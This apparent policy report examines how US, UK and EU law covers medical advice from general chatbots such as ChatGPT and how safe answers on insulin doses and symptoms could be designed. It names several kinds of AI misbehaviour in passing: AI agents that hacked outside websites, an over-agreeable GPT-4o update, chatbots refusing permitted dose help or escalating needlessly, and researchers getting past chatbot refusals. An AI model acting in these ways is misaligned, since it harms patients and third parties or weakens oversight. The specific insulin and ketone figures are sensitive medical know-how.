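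In the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Most concern AI that hospitals and clinics buy and use, where a health service can check the product and a clinician can notice mistakes. For general chatbots, the updated definition matters most. If it still depends on the manufacturer's statements, ChatGPT's position in Britain will barely change.

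### Calls for approval, and products kept out of Europe

In 2023, around the time of the MHRA's first statement on chatbots, Stephen Gilbert, Hugh Harvey and colleagues argued in *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices*, published in *Nature Medicine*, that device law already covers chatbots used in patient care and that they were too unreliable to pass. They are right about the law for chatbots sold for patient care, but their argument doesn't apply to general products that patients take up by themselves, which recital 19 appears to exclude. Their judgment of reliability described the models of 2023, and UpDoc has since shown in the United States that a product with a language model can get clearance if fixed rules control the dose.

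A supporter of approval can still point out that a language model's stated purpose is a poor guide to what it does. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* found that the behaviour of such products can change significantly because of the model alone. A maker may sincerely intend its product to be a general assistant and still release an update that makes it recommend doses more readily.

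No European device regulator is publicly known to have acted against the maker of a general chatbot. The clearest sign of caution has come from OpenAI, which kept ChatGPT Health out of the EU and the UK and launched its replacement only in the United States. Possible reasons include device law, Europe's strict rules on health data, and the fact that a connection to American hospital records would be of little use to patients in Europe.

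## Which other laws apply to a chatbot that is not regulated as a medical device?

A chatbot that is not regulated as a medical device is still a consumer product. Its maker can't mislead customers about it, has to protect some of the data it collects, and may have to compensate people the chatbot injures. Lawmakers wrote few of these rules with medical advice in mind, and most of them do little until a company has misled or hurt somebody.

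### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before a patient is harmed.

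The FTC has most experience with false health claims. In 2015 it took action against the sellers of two phone apps that claimed, without adequate evidence, to detect melanoma from photographs. It could do the same if a company advertised that its chatbot calculates insulin doses safely. If the company had made no such claim and the chatbot recommended a wrong dose, the FTC would probably have to argue that the company's conduct was unfair. The company could reply that its chatbot helps millions of people and that users can check answers with a clinician. The second argument is weak when the clinic is closed and the patient has no reason to doubt the answer.

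The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) links the inquiry to AI agents that hacked outside websites. Health advice is not publicly known to be part of the inquiry, but the requests about marketing and safeguards could still turn up documents about medical answers.

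The FTC can also order companies to hand over information for a market study, as it did for chatbots in 2025. Such a study could show how often chatbots recommend doses, but these inquiries can take years (Claims Journal, 2025) and normally end in a report.

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, alleges that the company's social media posts promote ChatGPT for managing healthcare without disclosing that it can be wrong. Florida is asking for a court order to stop the alleged practices and for civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). On 14 October at least eight more states sued OpenAI under their own consumer laws. Iowa's suit alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice (Levy, 2026), but the cases are largely about harm to children.

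Florida's complaint cites the experiment by Bean and colleagues as evidence that ChatGPT's medical advice is unreliable. OpenAI can cite the same experiment in its defence, because the models did much better without a human user. The complaint's claims about advertising are stronger, since a company controls its own advertisements. But if Florida won on those claims, OpenAI might only have to add a warning to its advertisements and could leave the chatbot's answers unchanged.

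### State laws on chatbots

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is providing their advice. The ban took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers both advertising and what the product does. The professional licensing boards enforce it and can seek an injunction, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. A board could therefore act against a chatbot that introduces itself as a doctor even if no one has yet followed its advice. A chatbot that calls itself an AI does not break this law by recommending 3 units of insulin too many.

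Later state laws mostly deal with children and mental health. By July 2026, seven states had enacted eight chatbot laws that year, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Most require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, and six require it to detect signs of self-harm or a mental health crisis. Several states also bar chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Maine treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). By July, no state had passed any of the year's broader bills to bar chatbots from posing as any kind of licensed clinician. A chatbot may therefore have a legal duty to respond properly when a user mentions suicide but no comparable duty when a user mentions vomiting and missed insulin.

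A California law from September requires chatbot developers to assess their models' risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Most people with heart failure or kidney disease are adults, so the law would do little for them.

#### Practising medicine without a licence

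States also prohibit unlicensed people from practising medicine. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a service on which users create and talk to AI characters, under its Medical Practice Act. Governor Shapiro's office said that one character had claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania and given an invalid licence number. The state asked for an injunction, which doesn't require proof that a patient was injured. As of that summer, according to Manatt Health, no court had ruled that the company broke the law.

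This theory fits a chatbot character with a fake licence much better than it fits ChatGPT, which doesn't normally claim to be a doctor. To use it against a general chatbot, a state would have to argue that recommending a treatment to a particular person is itself the practice of medicine. That argument could go too far, because software can't hold a medical licence, so a ruling for the state might ban useful answers along with dangerous ones.

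A New York bill, S7263, would take a similar approach by letting people sue over "substantive" chatbot advice that only a licensed professional may give. Notifying users that the chatbot isn't human would not be a defence. The bill was still pending when the law firm Perkins Coie analysed it in *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*.

#### Federal pressure on the states

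In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the department has to persuade a court. According to Manatt Health, it has gone to court once, joining xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on AI discrimination. A court paused enforcement in April 2026, and Colorado replaced the law with a much narrower one in May.

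Congress could override state laws directly. A draft bill released in June would block states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but would not affect their general laws or their rules on how people use AI. The consumer protection suits and California's ban on posing as a clinician would probably survive. A state law that required developers to test medical answers before releasing a model might not survive, although it would do more to prevent a dosing error than the suits or the ban.

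### Suing after an injury

Malpractice law covers clinicians who have taken on a patient, so people injured by a chatbot's advice mostly have to rely on product liability and negligence. Suppose a chatbot recommends a correction dose without asking about active insulin, and a child has a severe low. The family could make three arguments:

- **Defective design:** a safer design was available, in which the chatbot asks about the last dose first. The study by Healey and colleagues would help here, because the models rarely made this mistake once a parent had mentioned recent insulin.
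- **Failure to warn:** the company knew about the problem, and a general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes didn't alert parents to it.
- **Negligence:** the company didn't take reasonable care, for example by releasing the model without testing for a mistake that researchers had already described.

The first two usually depend on the chatbot being a product, and American courts have been reluctant to treat information as one. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but it distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot that explains what insulin does resembles the guide, but one that calculates a dose from a patient's numbers is closer to the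 charts.

The most relevant ruling on chatbots came in May 2025, in a case about the suicide of a teenager who had used Character.AI. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed to the extent they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

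#### How a company can defend itself

Companies can cite terms of use in their defense if these tell customers not to rely on the chatbot for medical decisions. In 2025 OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia partly because it had warned about errors, but the person who received the false statement hadn't believed it, unlike a patient who takes a dose the chatbot recommends. Courts are also often unwilling to let a consumer contract excuse a company from liability for physical injury.

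Causation is probably harder for patients to prove than what the chatbot advised, because their illness could also have caused the outcome, as in the Winters and Wan cases. If the conversation was saved, the advice is much easier to prove than something a friend said over the phone.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what other people post. This defence looks weak for chatbots because they write their own replies, although no appeals court has settled the point. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

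No US court is publicly known to have held a chatbot maker liable for medical advice that injured a patient. States introduced about 20 AI liability bills in 2026, according to Manatt Health, and none had passed by July. The threat of a large damages award may already make companies more careful, but it can't guarantee that anyone tests for a particular mistake.

### The new European directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet, whereas US law is uncertain on this point. A company that offers its chatbot commercially is covered even if the chatbot is free to use. ChatGPT was released before the cutoff date, but a substantial update counts as a new release, so a major new model could bring it under the directive.

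An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use. Under European device law, by contrast, the manufacturer's stated purpose largely decides whether the rules apply. OpenAI publishes figures on how many people ask about health, so it would struggle to argue that a question about medicines was unforeseeable. It also can't use its terms of service to exclude liability.

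The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant documents to the patient, and presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it if the patient shows that it is likely.

However, the directive's explanatory text states that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker will probably argue that a bad dose is also just wrong information. The patient's best reply is that the software calculated the dose for her and that the defect is in how it calculates. Courts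 haven't yet decided between these arguments.

Britain is no longer bound by EU directives. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the older European rules, which leave unclear whether software sold on its own is a product.

### Who protects an uploaded health record?

The main US health-privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them. A hospital must protect a patient's potassium results under HIPAA. If she downloads them and uploads them to a chatbot, HIPAA generally doesn't protect the uploaded copy, because the chatbot's maker is working for her, not the hospital. The same is true if she tells the hospital to send her record straight to the app. Doctor–patient privilege doesn't cover what she types either, so a court could order the company to hand it over.

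Other laws fill part of the gap. The FTC can act if a company breaks its privacy promises. Its Health Breach Notification Rule also requires many health apps to tell users when somebody obtains their records without their consent, including when the company itself shared them. In 2023 the drug-discount service GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the agency accused it of sharing users' health information with advertisers and not notifying the users. The rule covers personal health records that can draw on several sources. This description fits Health in ChatGPT well, but it fits a single blood test pasted into an ordinary chat much less well.

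Some states impose further requirements. Washington requires consent for many uses of health data and lets people sue. California's medical confidentiality law can treat a company as a healthcare provider if its software is designed to store medical information so that users can manage a condition. Colorado bars chatbots from implying that HIPAA-style confidentiality protects what users tell them, according to *6 states regulating AI in mental health* from Becker's Behavioral Health.

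European law regulates health data more closely. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart, health information is a special category that a company usually needs explicit consent to use. The company must also assess high-risk uses of personal data before they begin. That check mainly covers how the company handles the patient's data, so a chatbot could process her potassium results lawfully and still tell her to use a salt substitute.

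### How these laws compare with device law

| Law | Proof before sale | Monitoring | Removal or correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device law | Required for most software that recommends treatment | The maker must report serious injuries | The maker can recall a product, and regulators can order it to |
| Consumer protection | Evidence for any health claims the company makes | Only if an investigation or order requires it | A court can stop a practice |
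| State chatbot laws | Rare, such as California's assessment of risks to children | Limited, and mostly about children and self-harm | A court can order changes |
| Liability | None | A lawsuit can expose internal records | Mostly compensation |
| Privacy | In Europe, an assessment of high-risk data use | Notices of data breaches | Regulators can order a company to delete data |

The EU's general product safety rules would add a risk analysis, accident reports and recalls, but lawyers disagree about whether they cover stand-alone software.

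A company can correct a chatbot much faster than most manufacturers can recall a physical device. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it made ChatGPT too agreeable. If an update made a chatbot confuse mg/dL with mmol/L more often, the company could fix that just as quickly. But outside device law, the company generally has no duty to look for the problem, report injuries to a health regulator, or warn patients who have already received a wrong dose.

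## What should a chatbot do when a patient asks for a dose, a diet or a judgement on a symptom?

The laws that cover general chatbots contain very little on how to answer a question about insulin or potassium. Like chatbots, nurses on telephone advice lines can't examine the patient. They generally rule out an emergency, then ask for the facts that matter, and only then give advice. No regulator has made this sequence a standard for general chatbots, but many of their failures in tests come from skipping a step.

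### The order of a safe answer

A chatbot should check for an emergency before it calculates or explains anything. If the patient's first message describes one, the reply should open with what to do. In the study by Draelos and colleagues, the physicians grading answers could mark a reply as problematic if it put a critical point at the end of a long text, where the patient was unlikely to see it.

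The chatbot should next ask questions whose answers could change its advice, such as when the patient last took insulin or, if they are asking about ibuprofen, whether they have kidney disease. It has to ask about these facts specifically, because a patient who doesn't know that they matter won't think to mention them in response to "tell me more".

Patients seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions before it answers theirs. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies at Google in which 163 people discussed their own health questions with a chatbot. In the first, one version had to ask between four and ten questions before answering, and participants valued this despite the delay. For the last study, the researchers tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash to seek context and compared it with the ordinary model. The 130 participants used both without knowing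 which was which, and rated the tuned version as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. These ratings don't show that its answers were safer. The paper also cites research in which language models did worse when they received information over several messages than when they received it all at once, so asking questions first could make a chatbot's answers worse.

Their final design showed the best answer so far in one column and the remaining questions in another. This layout suits someone who wants to understand a test result, but it would be dangerous for insulin dosing, because a hungry or frightened patient might take the provisional dose without answering the remaining questions.

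The chatbot should then distinguish general information, such as "many salt substitutes contain potassium", from instructions to a particular patient, such as "use half a teaspoon". When a patient needs instructions, the best source is usually the plan her clinic has already given her. Many people with heart failure have written instructions for sudden weight gain, and people with type 1 diabetes often have a sick-day plan. A chatbot can check that the plan is recent and then help the patient find the instruction that applies to her current situation.

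A chatbot's warning about uncertainty is most useful when it's specific. A patient who reads "I can't tell whether your pump is delivering insulin" knows to check the pump, but "I can make mistakes" gives them nothing to check.

Some decisions should stay with a clinician, including stopping a prescribed drug or changing an insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio. Leaving such a decision to a clinician or an existing care plan is called deferral. Deferral alone isn't enough, because the patient also needs to know what to do during the hours before anyone replies. She then needs a handoff, which is a transfer to a named human service with the information that service needs. A good handoff also includes a time limit and instructions in case nobody answers.

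The table applies these steps to one question about diet and another about a symptom.

| Step | Kidney disease: "Can I use a salt substitute?" | Heart failure: "I've gained two kilos in three days" |
|---|---|---|
| Check for an emergency | New muscle weakness or an irregular heartbeat | Breathlessness at rest, chest pain or fainting |
| Ask what changes the answer | Latest potassium result, its date, and current medicines | Swelling, breathlessness when lying flat, missed tablets |
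| Explain | Many substitutes contain potassium, which failing kidneys may not clear | A gain this fast is often fluid |
| Use the existing plan | Any potassium limit from the kidney clinic | The clinic's instructions for weight gain |
| State the uncertainty | Potassium may have changed since the last test | A chatbot can't listen to her lungs |
| Defer | Whether this patient can use one safely | Any diuretic dose the plan doesn't cover |
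| Hand off | Kidney clinic or dietitian, before using it | Heart failure nurse today, or emergency services if she is breathless at rest |

### The same message, answered badly and well

This example is not medical advice. Suppose the woman from the earlier dose calculation, who wears an insulin pump, wakes at one in the morning. She has vomited twice and her glucose is 300 mg/dL (16.7 mmol/L). She gives a chatbot her target of 108 mg/dL and her correction factor of 36 mg/dL per unit, and asks how much insulin to take.

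#### The bad answer

The chatbot subtracts her target from her glucose, divides the result by 36 and gets 5.3 units. It tells her to take that dose through her pump, sip some water and check again in the morning. It then suggests she talk to her doctor if she is worried.

The arithmetic is correct, but the chatbot doesn't mention ketones or ask about her last dose. She took a 4-unit correction at eleven, and if that insulin is still working, another 5.3 units could be too much. But her glucose has risen since then, so the pump's tubing may be blocked. If so, neither dose will reach her, and a chatbot that subtracted the earlier 4 units would be subtracting insulin she never received. She could go back to bed believing she had treated the problem while ketoacidosis developed. The chatbot advises her to talk to her doctor but gives no phone number or deadline, and the surgery is closed.

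#### The good answer

The first reply is short. It warns her that vomiting and high glucose in type 1 diabetes can mean ketoacidosis, and tells her to test her ketones now. It lists the signs that mean she should call emergency services without finishing the conversation: deep or fast breathing, drowsiness or confusion, abdominal pain, or being unable to keep water down. If she can't test for ketones, she should get urgent care, because a glucose reading can't rule out ketoacidosis.

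She replies that her blood ketones are 2.4 mmol/L, she has none of those signs and she is keeping down sips of water. Under widely used sick-day guidance, a level below 0.6 is normal and above 3 is an emergency. At 2.4 she is at risk of ketoacidosis and needs to speak to a clinician tonight. The chatbot asks when she last took insulin and whether she has a sick-day plan. She mentions the 4 units at eleven and says she replaced the pump's infusion set (the tubing and the small tube under her skin) that evening.

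In the second reply, the chatbot explains that the pump may not be delivering insulin. The usual advice is to inject the extra insulin with a pen or syringe and then replace the infusion set. She also still needs background insulin, even though she isn't eating. The chatbot refers her to her sick-day plan and the hospital's on-call diabetes team for the size of the dose instead of using the correction formula.

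The plan could give a very different dose. A common British rule is to add 10% of the day's total insulin when ketones are between 1.5 and 3 mmol/L and 20% when they are above 3, and to repeat the dose every two hours if ketones stay raised. For someone who takes 50 units a day, that means 5 extra units at a ketone level of 2.4 mmol/L and 10 at 3.2. If glucose is the same, the correction formula gives 5.3 units at both ketone levels.

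The chatbot tells her to ring the on-call team now. She should go to the emergency department if nobody answers within 15 minutes, if she vomits again or if her ketones reach 3. Somebody else should drive. The 15 minutes is a design choice, but sick-day guidance is clear that she shouldn't wait until morning. The chatbot also writes a summary for her to read out:

> I have type 1 diabetes and use a pump. I've vomited twice since midnight but am keeping down sips of water. At 1:10 am, my glucose was 300 mg/dL and my ketones were 2.4 mmol/L. I took 4 units through the pump at 11 pm, and my glucose has risen since. I put in a new infusion set this evening. I have no abdominal pain, and my breathing is normal.

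Some patients need help sooner. Children become dehydrated faster, and ketoacidosis can develop at near-normal glucose in pregnancy or in people taking SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that make the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. A chatbot that relied on the glucose reading alone could miss ketoacidosis in these cases.

### Should a chatbot do the sums?

Most requests for a dose are less dramatic. The same woman might be well, about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, and want help applying the bolus formula with the ratios her clinic set.

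There are good reasons to refuse. A chatbot can't check that she has remembered her settings correctly, and one wrong input can add several units to the dose. A language model may also confuse mg/dL with mmol/L or leave out insulin still active from an earlier dose. She is more likely to trust a neatly presented number than one she worked out by hand, and if the chatbot is right for a month, she may stop checking. A dedicated calculator, which many pumps already include, avoids several of these mistakes.

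The argument for helping is that her clinician has already made the medical decisions by choosing the ratio, the target and the correction factor. The clinician expects her to do this sum several times a day, sometimes when she is exhausted or her glucose is low enough to affect her thinking. A chatbot that writes out 6 + 3 − 2 = 7 lets her check every term.

Refusing can hurt her too, because she still needs insulin for the meal in front of her. If she remembers taking 10 units for a similar plate yesterday and takes 10 again, she gets 3 units too many, the same error she would have made if a chatbot had misread the meal as 90 g. The refusal would look safe in the company's records because the wrong dose came from the patient. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA asks whether it should sometimes compare a device that uses generative AI with the care people would probably get without it,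 which might be a delayed review or none at all.

A chatbot could also explain the formula and let her do the calculation. This answer is less directive, but she is tired and has just asked for help with the arithmetic.

The case for helping is stronger if the patient is well and supplies every setting herself. The chatbot should first point her to the calculator in her pump or meter if she has one. Otherwise it should confirm the units of measurement and ask about recent insulin, planned exercise and her usual dose for a similar meal. It should run the calculation in ordinary code, as UpDoc does, and show each step. If she typed a ratio of 1 unit per 1 g by mistake, the dose for the meal alone would be 60 units, and comparing it with her usual dose would expose the error.

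The chatbot should stop calculating a meal dose if the patient is vomiting, has raised ketones or has low glucose, which she needs to treat first. It should never replace a missing ratio with a textbook average. If she has lost her settings, she needs her diabetes team. Until she reaches them, choosing a meal with its carbohydrate on the label means she does not have to guess that amount.

No published trial seems to have compared refusing with helping under these conditions, so this remains a judgement. A company might also refuse for legal reasons, since a dosing function would make it much harder to deny that its product has a medical purpose.

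### The FDA's three safety elements

The FDA's August discussion paper contains the most detailed official thinking on how such systems should behave, although it applies only to medical devices and isn't guidance. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas that the agency suggests testing, three of which concern safety.

The first is recognising danger and escalating, which means directing the patient to more urgent care. A test would measure how soon a system escalates as a conversation develops, and whether it avoids reassuring the patient too much. A patient might first say she is thirsty and tired, and mention vomiting only in her third message. If the system had already attributed her symptoms to a stomach bug, it would have to change its advice at once.

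The second element is staying within scope. Testers would try to push the system beyond its purpose with trick prompts, emotional pressure or a long conversation that gradually changes subject. A patient may do the same without bad intentions, by pleading for a dose because nobody at the clinic is answering. This element is hard to apply to a general chatbot, which has no narrow purpose. Its maker would have to set limits for each kind of request, for example by allowing it to explain a correction factor but not to choose one.

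The third element combines calibration with deferral. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, and it should leave a decision to a clinician when it lacks good grounds for an answer. According to Innolitics, the FDA would treat false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. The models' confidence scores in Street's photograph experiment were badly calibrated.

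A system would fail for being too cautious if it refused requests within its scope or escalated too readily. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the harms of over-escalation as unnecessary care, pressure on services, anxiety and a gradual loss of trust. The loss of trust can also delay care later. For example, a man with heart failure may ignore a chatbot's third warning if the first two sent him to hospital unnecessarily.

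#### When information becomes an instruction

The FDA would judge risk by how independently a function acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. In its examples, advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk and advice on adjusting basal insulin is high risk, though in both cases the software only provides information.

The agency thinks an answer becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, more personal or more focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". Hall Render reports that, in the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an answer that directs action less directive. For example, "Someone with your settings would typically take 5.3 units, but talk to your doctor" still gives the woman a dose to take.

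According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier because patients are less able to judge its answers, and how to treat conversations that drift from information to instructions. Conversations about self-management often drift in this way, so testing only single questions would miss some of the most important failures.

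### What companies and a diabetes network advise

OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits using its services for tailored medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The policy governs what customers may do and doesn't by itself stop ChatGPT from answering. The company's Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, has been more relevant to the answers. Under its 2025 versions, models should give useful medical information without giving regulated advice, and keep disclaimers short. This guidance is easy to apply to a question about creatinine, but much harder to apply when a patient has her own ratios and wants a calculation.

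Anthropic's 2025 usage policy treated medical guidance to consumers as high-risk. A business offering it through Claude had to disclose that it was using AI and have a qualified professional review the output before it reached the customer. General wellness advice was exempt. Few patients using a chatbot at home have a professional to review the reply, so this rule suits a clinic's software better than direct use. Google's terms for developers who build on Gemini have prohibited using it to provide medical advice, and the company tells users of its own Gemini app not to rely on the answers as medical advice. These rules mostly protect against misuse by businesses or overreliance by customers, and don't set out when a chatbot must ask about ketones.

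DTN-UK gives more practical advice in its January 2026 statement. Its nine policy points are to:

1. teach people that AI tends to fill in missing information to keep a conversation going, so a wrong answer can sound confident;
2. explain that AI offers estimates and pattern recognition, not definitive medical advice;
3. tell people to check its output against reliable real-world data;
4. require careful review of any change it suggests to insulin doses, basal rates or other pump settings;
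5. encourage specific inputs, such as food weights and exact time periods;
6. warn that it can misread images and misrepresent data;
7. warn against relying on it for critical, urgent decisions, especially insulin adjustments;
8. emphasise that it can't fully account for a person's physiology and way of life;
9. make clear that it can't replace regular consultations with the diabetes team.

The fifth point has good support, since chatbots estimated carbohydrate much better from weighed ingredients than from photographs. The fourth is less clear because it doesn't specify who should review a suggested change, and a patient who could spot a bad correction factor might not have needed to ask. All nine points concern what people with diabetes and their clinicians should know or do, but developers could also act on several of them, for example by making the chatbot ask for food weights or stop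 when someone wants an urgent insulin adjustment.

### Disclaimers and refusals in practice

Chatbots now rarely warn users that they aren't doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put each of 500 medical questions three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

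The trend is clear, though the 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. The tests used the developer interface, so they didn't capture any fixed notice that a chat app shows on screen. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. "I suggest you consult your physician" didn't count, so answers without a disclaimer could still have included advice to get help.

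Even the older model's warnings were poorly distributed for someone managing a long-term illness. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. Adapting disclaimers is a good idea, but including one in every answer would help only if people took notice.

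The evidence that disclaimers prompt people to seek a second opinion is weak. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot answers on problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants said they would seek a second opinion. Between 11% and 36% of participants agreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate, and the figure was highest for an answer about a headache with disturbed vision. No clinician had checked which answers were accurate. The survey also can't isolate the effect of the disclaimers, because other features of the answers varied along with them.

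Todkar (2026), a school student, surveyed 52 people for *The Transparency Trap* and found no significant difference between putting a disclaimer at the top, putting it at the end and leaving it out. Some respondents trusted the text more because they took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 among those who saw one in bold, so the question may not have measured much.

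General advice to be sceptical may not work either. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, telling some participants to stay sceptical and check every piece of AI advice helped in only one of four experiments. The tasks weren't medical, and a patient with more at stake might try harder. But she would still need something to check the reply against. A prompt to test her ketones gives her that, whereas a general warning only makes her doubt the reply.

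Refusals are unreliable too. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *FDARxBench*, tested models on questions about drug labels, including some the models should have declined, and found substantial gaps in safe refusal. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that whether a chatbot refused to recommend a remedy seemed to depend more on changes to its software than on the complaint, and the researchers often got around the refusals. Homeopathic remedies are very different from insulin, but a patient who meets the same inconsistency may learn to rephrase her question when a chatbot refuses to answer. A refusal that included the on-call team's number would at least give her a better option.

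## How could the regulatory gap be closed, and what would that cost?

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper contains the most developed official ideas for regulating medical software that uses generative AI. These ideas would apply only to products that count as devices, so covering ordinary chatbots would require further measures. The alternatives range from enforcing current law more strictly to leaving chatbots alone.

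### The FDA's risk grid

The FDA is considering a grid with two axes. The first is how far the software directs people or acts by itself. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four levels:

1. information that doesn't direct anyone, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease;
2. information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care;
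3. action that a health professional supervises;
4. action without supervision.

The second axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output would cause, from limited to severe. Software acting alone would carry less risk if it prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat than if it started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. According to Innolitics, advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care and advice on adjusting basal insulin are both high on the grid.

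The table extends those examples to the four kinds of request that patients make. The placements are judgements, not the FDA's.

| Kind of request | Example | Directs or acts? | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | What does a creatinine test measure? | Doesn't direct | Limited |
| Interpreting the person's own data | Is my potassium rising over these four tests? | Doesn't direct at first | Moderate to severe |
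| Recommending an action | How much insulin should I take for this plate? | Directs action | Severe |
| Judging urgency | I'm at 300 and vomiting. Can it wait until morning? | Directs action | Severe |

All four stay in the informational half of the grid because the patient injects the insulin herself. Most of the difference in risk therefore comes from the second axis, which depends on the patient as much as on the question. A question about salt substitutes, for example, is riskier when the patient's kidneys are failing. A company that sells a kidney app knows roughly who its users are, but the maker of a general chatbot often doesn't.

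### Testing software like a doctor

Regulators usually test software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. In a passage quoted by RAPS, the FDA acknowledges that generative AI's range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test this way. The agency is therefore considering a "competency-based" approach that borrows from medical training, since doctors aren't tested on every possible patient either.

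It would start with benchmarking, or standardised tests of the finished product before patients use it. Besides the three safety elements, Innolitics lists seven other areas to test, and several match failures that researchers have already found in chatbots. Tests of quantitative skill would cover unit conversions, doses adjusted for kidney function and implausible values, so they should catch a model that mixes up mg/dL and mmol/L. A test of information gathering could show whether the chatbot asks about the last insulin dose. Robustness tests would repeat and rephrase the same question, much as Street did with his photographs of meals.

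The maker would then have to confirm the results under clinical conditions. It could run the software on past patients' data, or use "shadow deployment", in which the software runs alongside real care but nobody acts on its output. More demanding options are conversations with trained actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, though not every product would need a trial.

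Shadow deployment can't show whether people managing their own condition would overlook a correct suggestion, as participants did in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, because no patient sees the answer. A chatbot that gives insulin advice directly to patients should be tested in a study with patients.

#### Less proof before sale, more checking after

The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" if the maker monitors the product more closely once it is on the market. The maker might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

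Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services to device makers, has lobbied for this trade since 2024. It argues that a study before launch captures one version of a model, while monitoring continues as the model changes. The argument is sound for common mistakes. If a chatbot omitted the warning about active insulin as often as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the study by Healey and colleagues, a reviewer who read 100 similar conversations would expect to find about 34 failures. But a random sample of 10,000 conversations would have only about a 1% chance of including a fatal error that occurred once in a million. Patients who used the product early would also bear risks that a trial might have found.

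Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA would rely on data collected after sale. The agency's guidance already allows such data to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers.

The FDA is already trying a limited version of this in its TEMPO pilot. The pilot exempts companies from the usual authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

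#### Files on the underlying model

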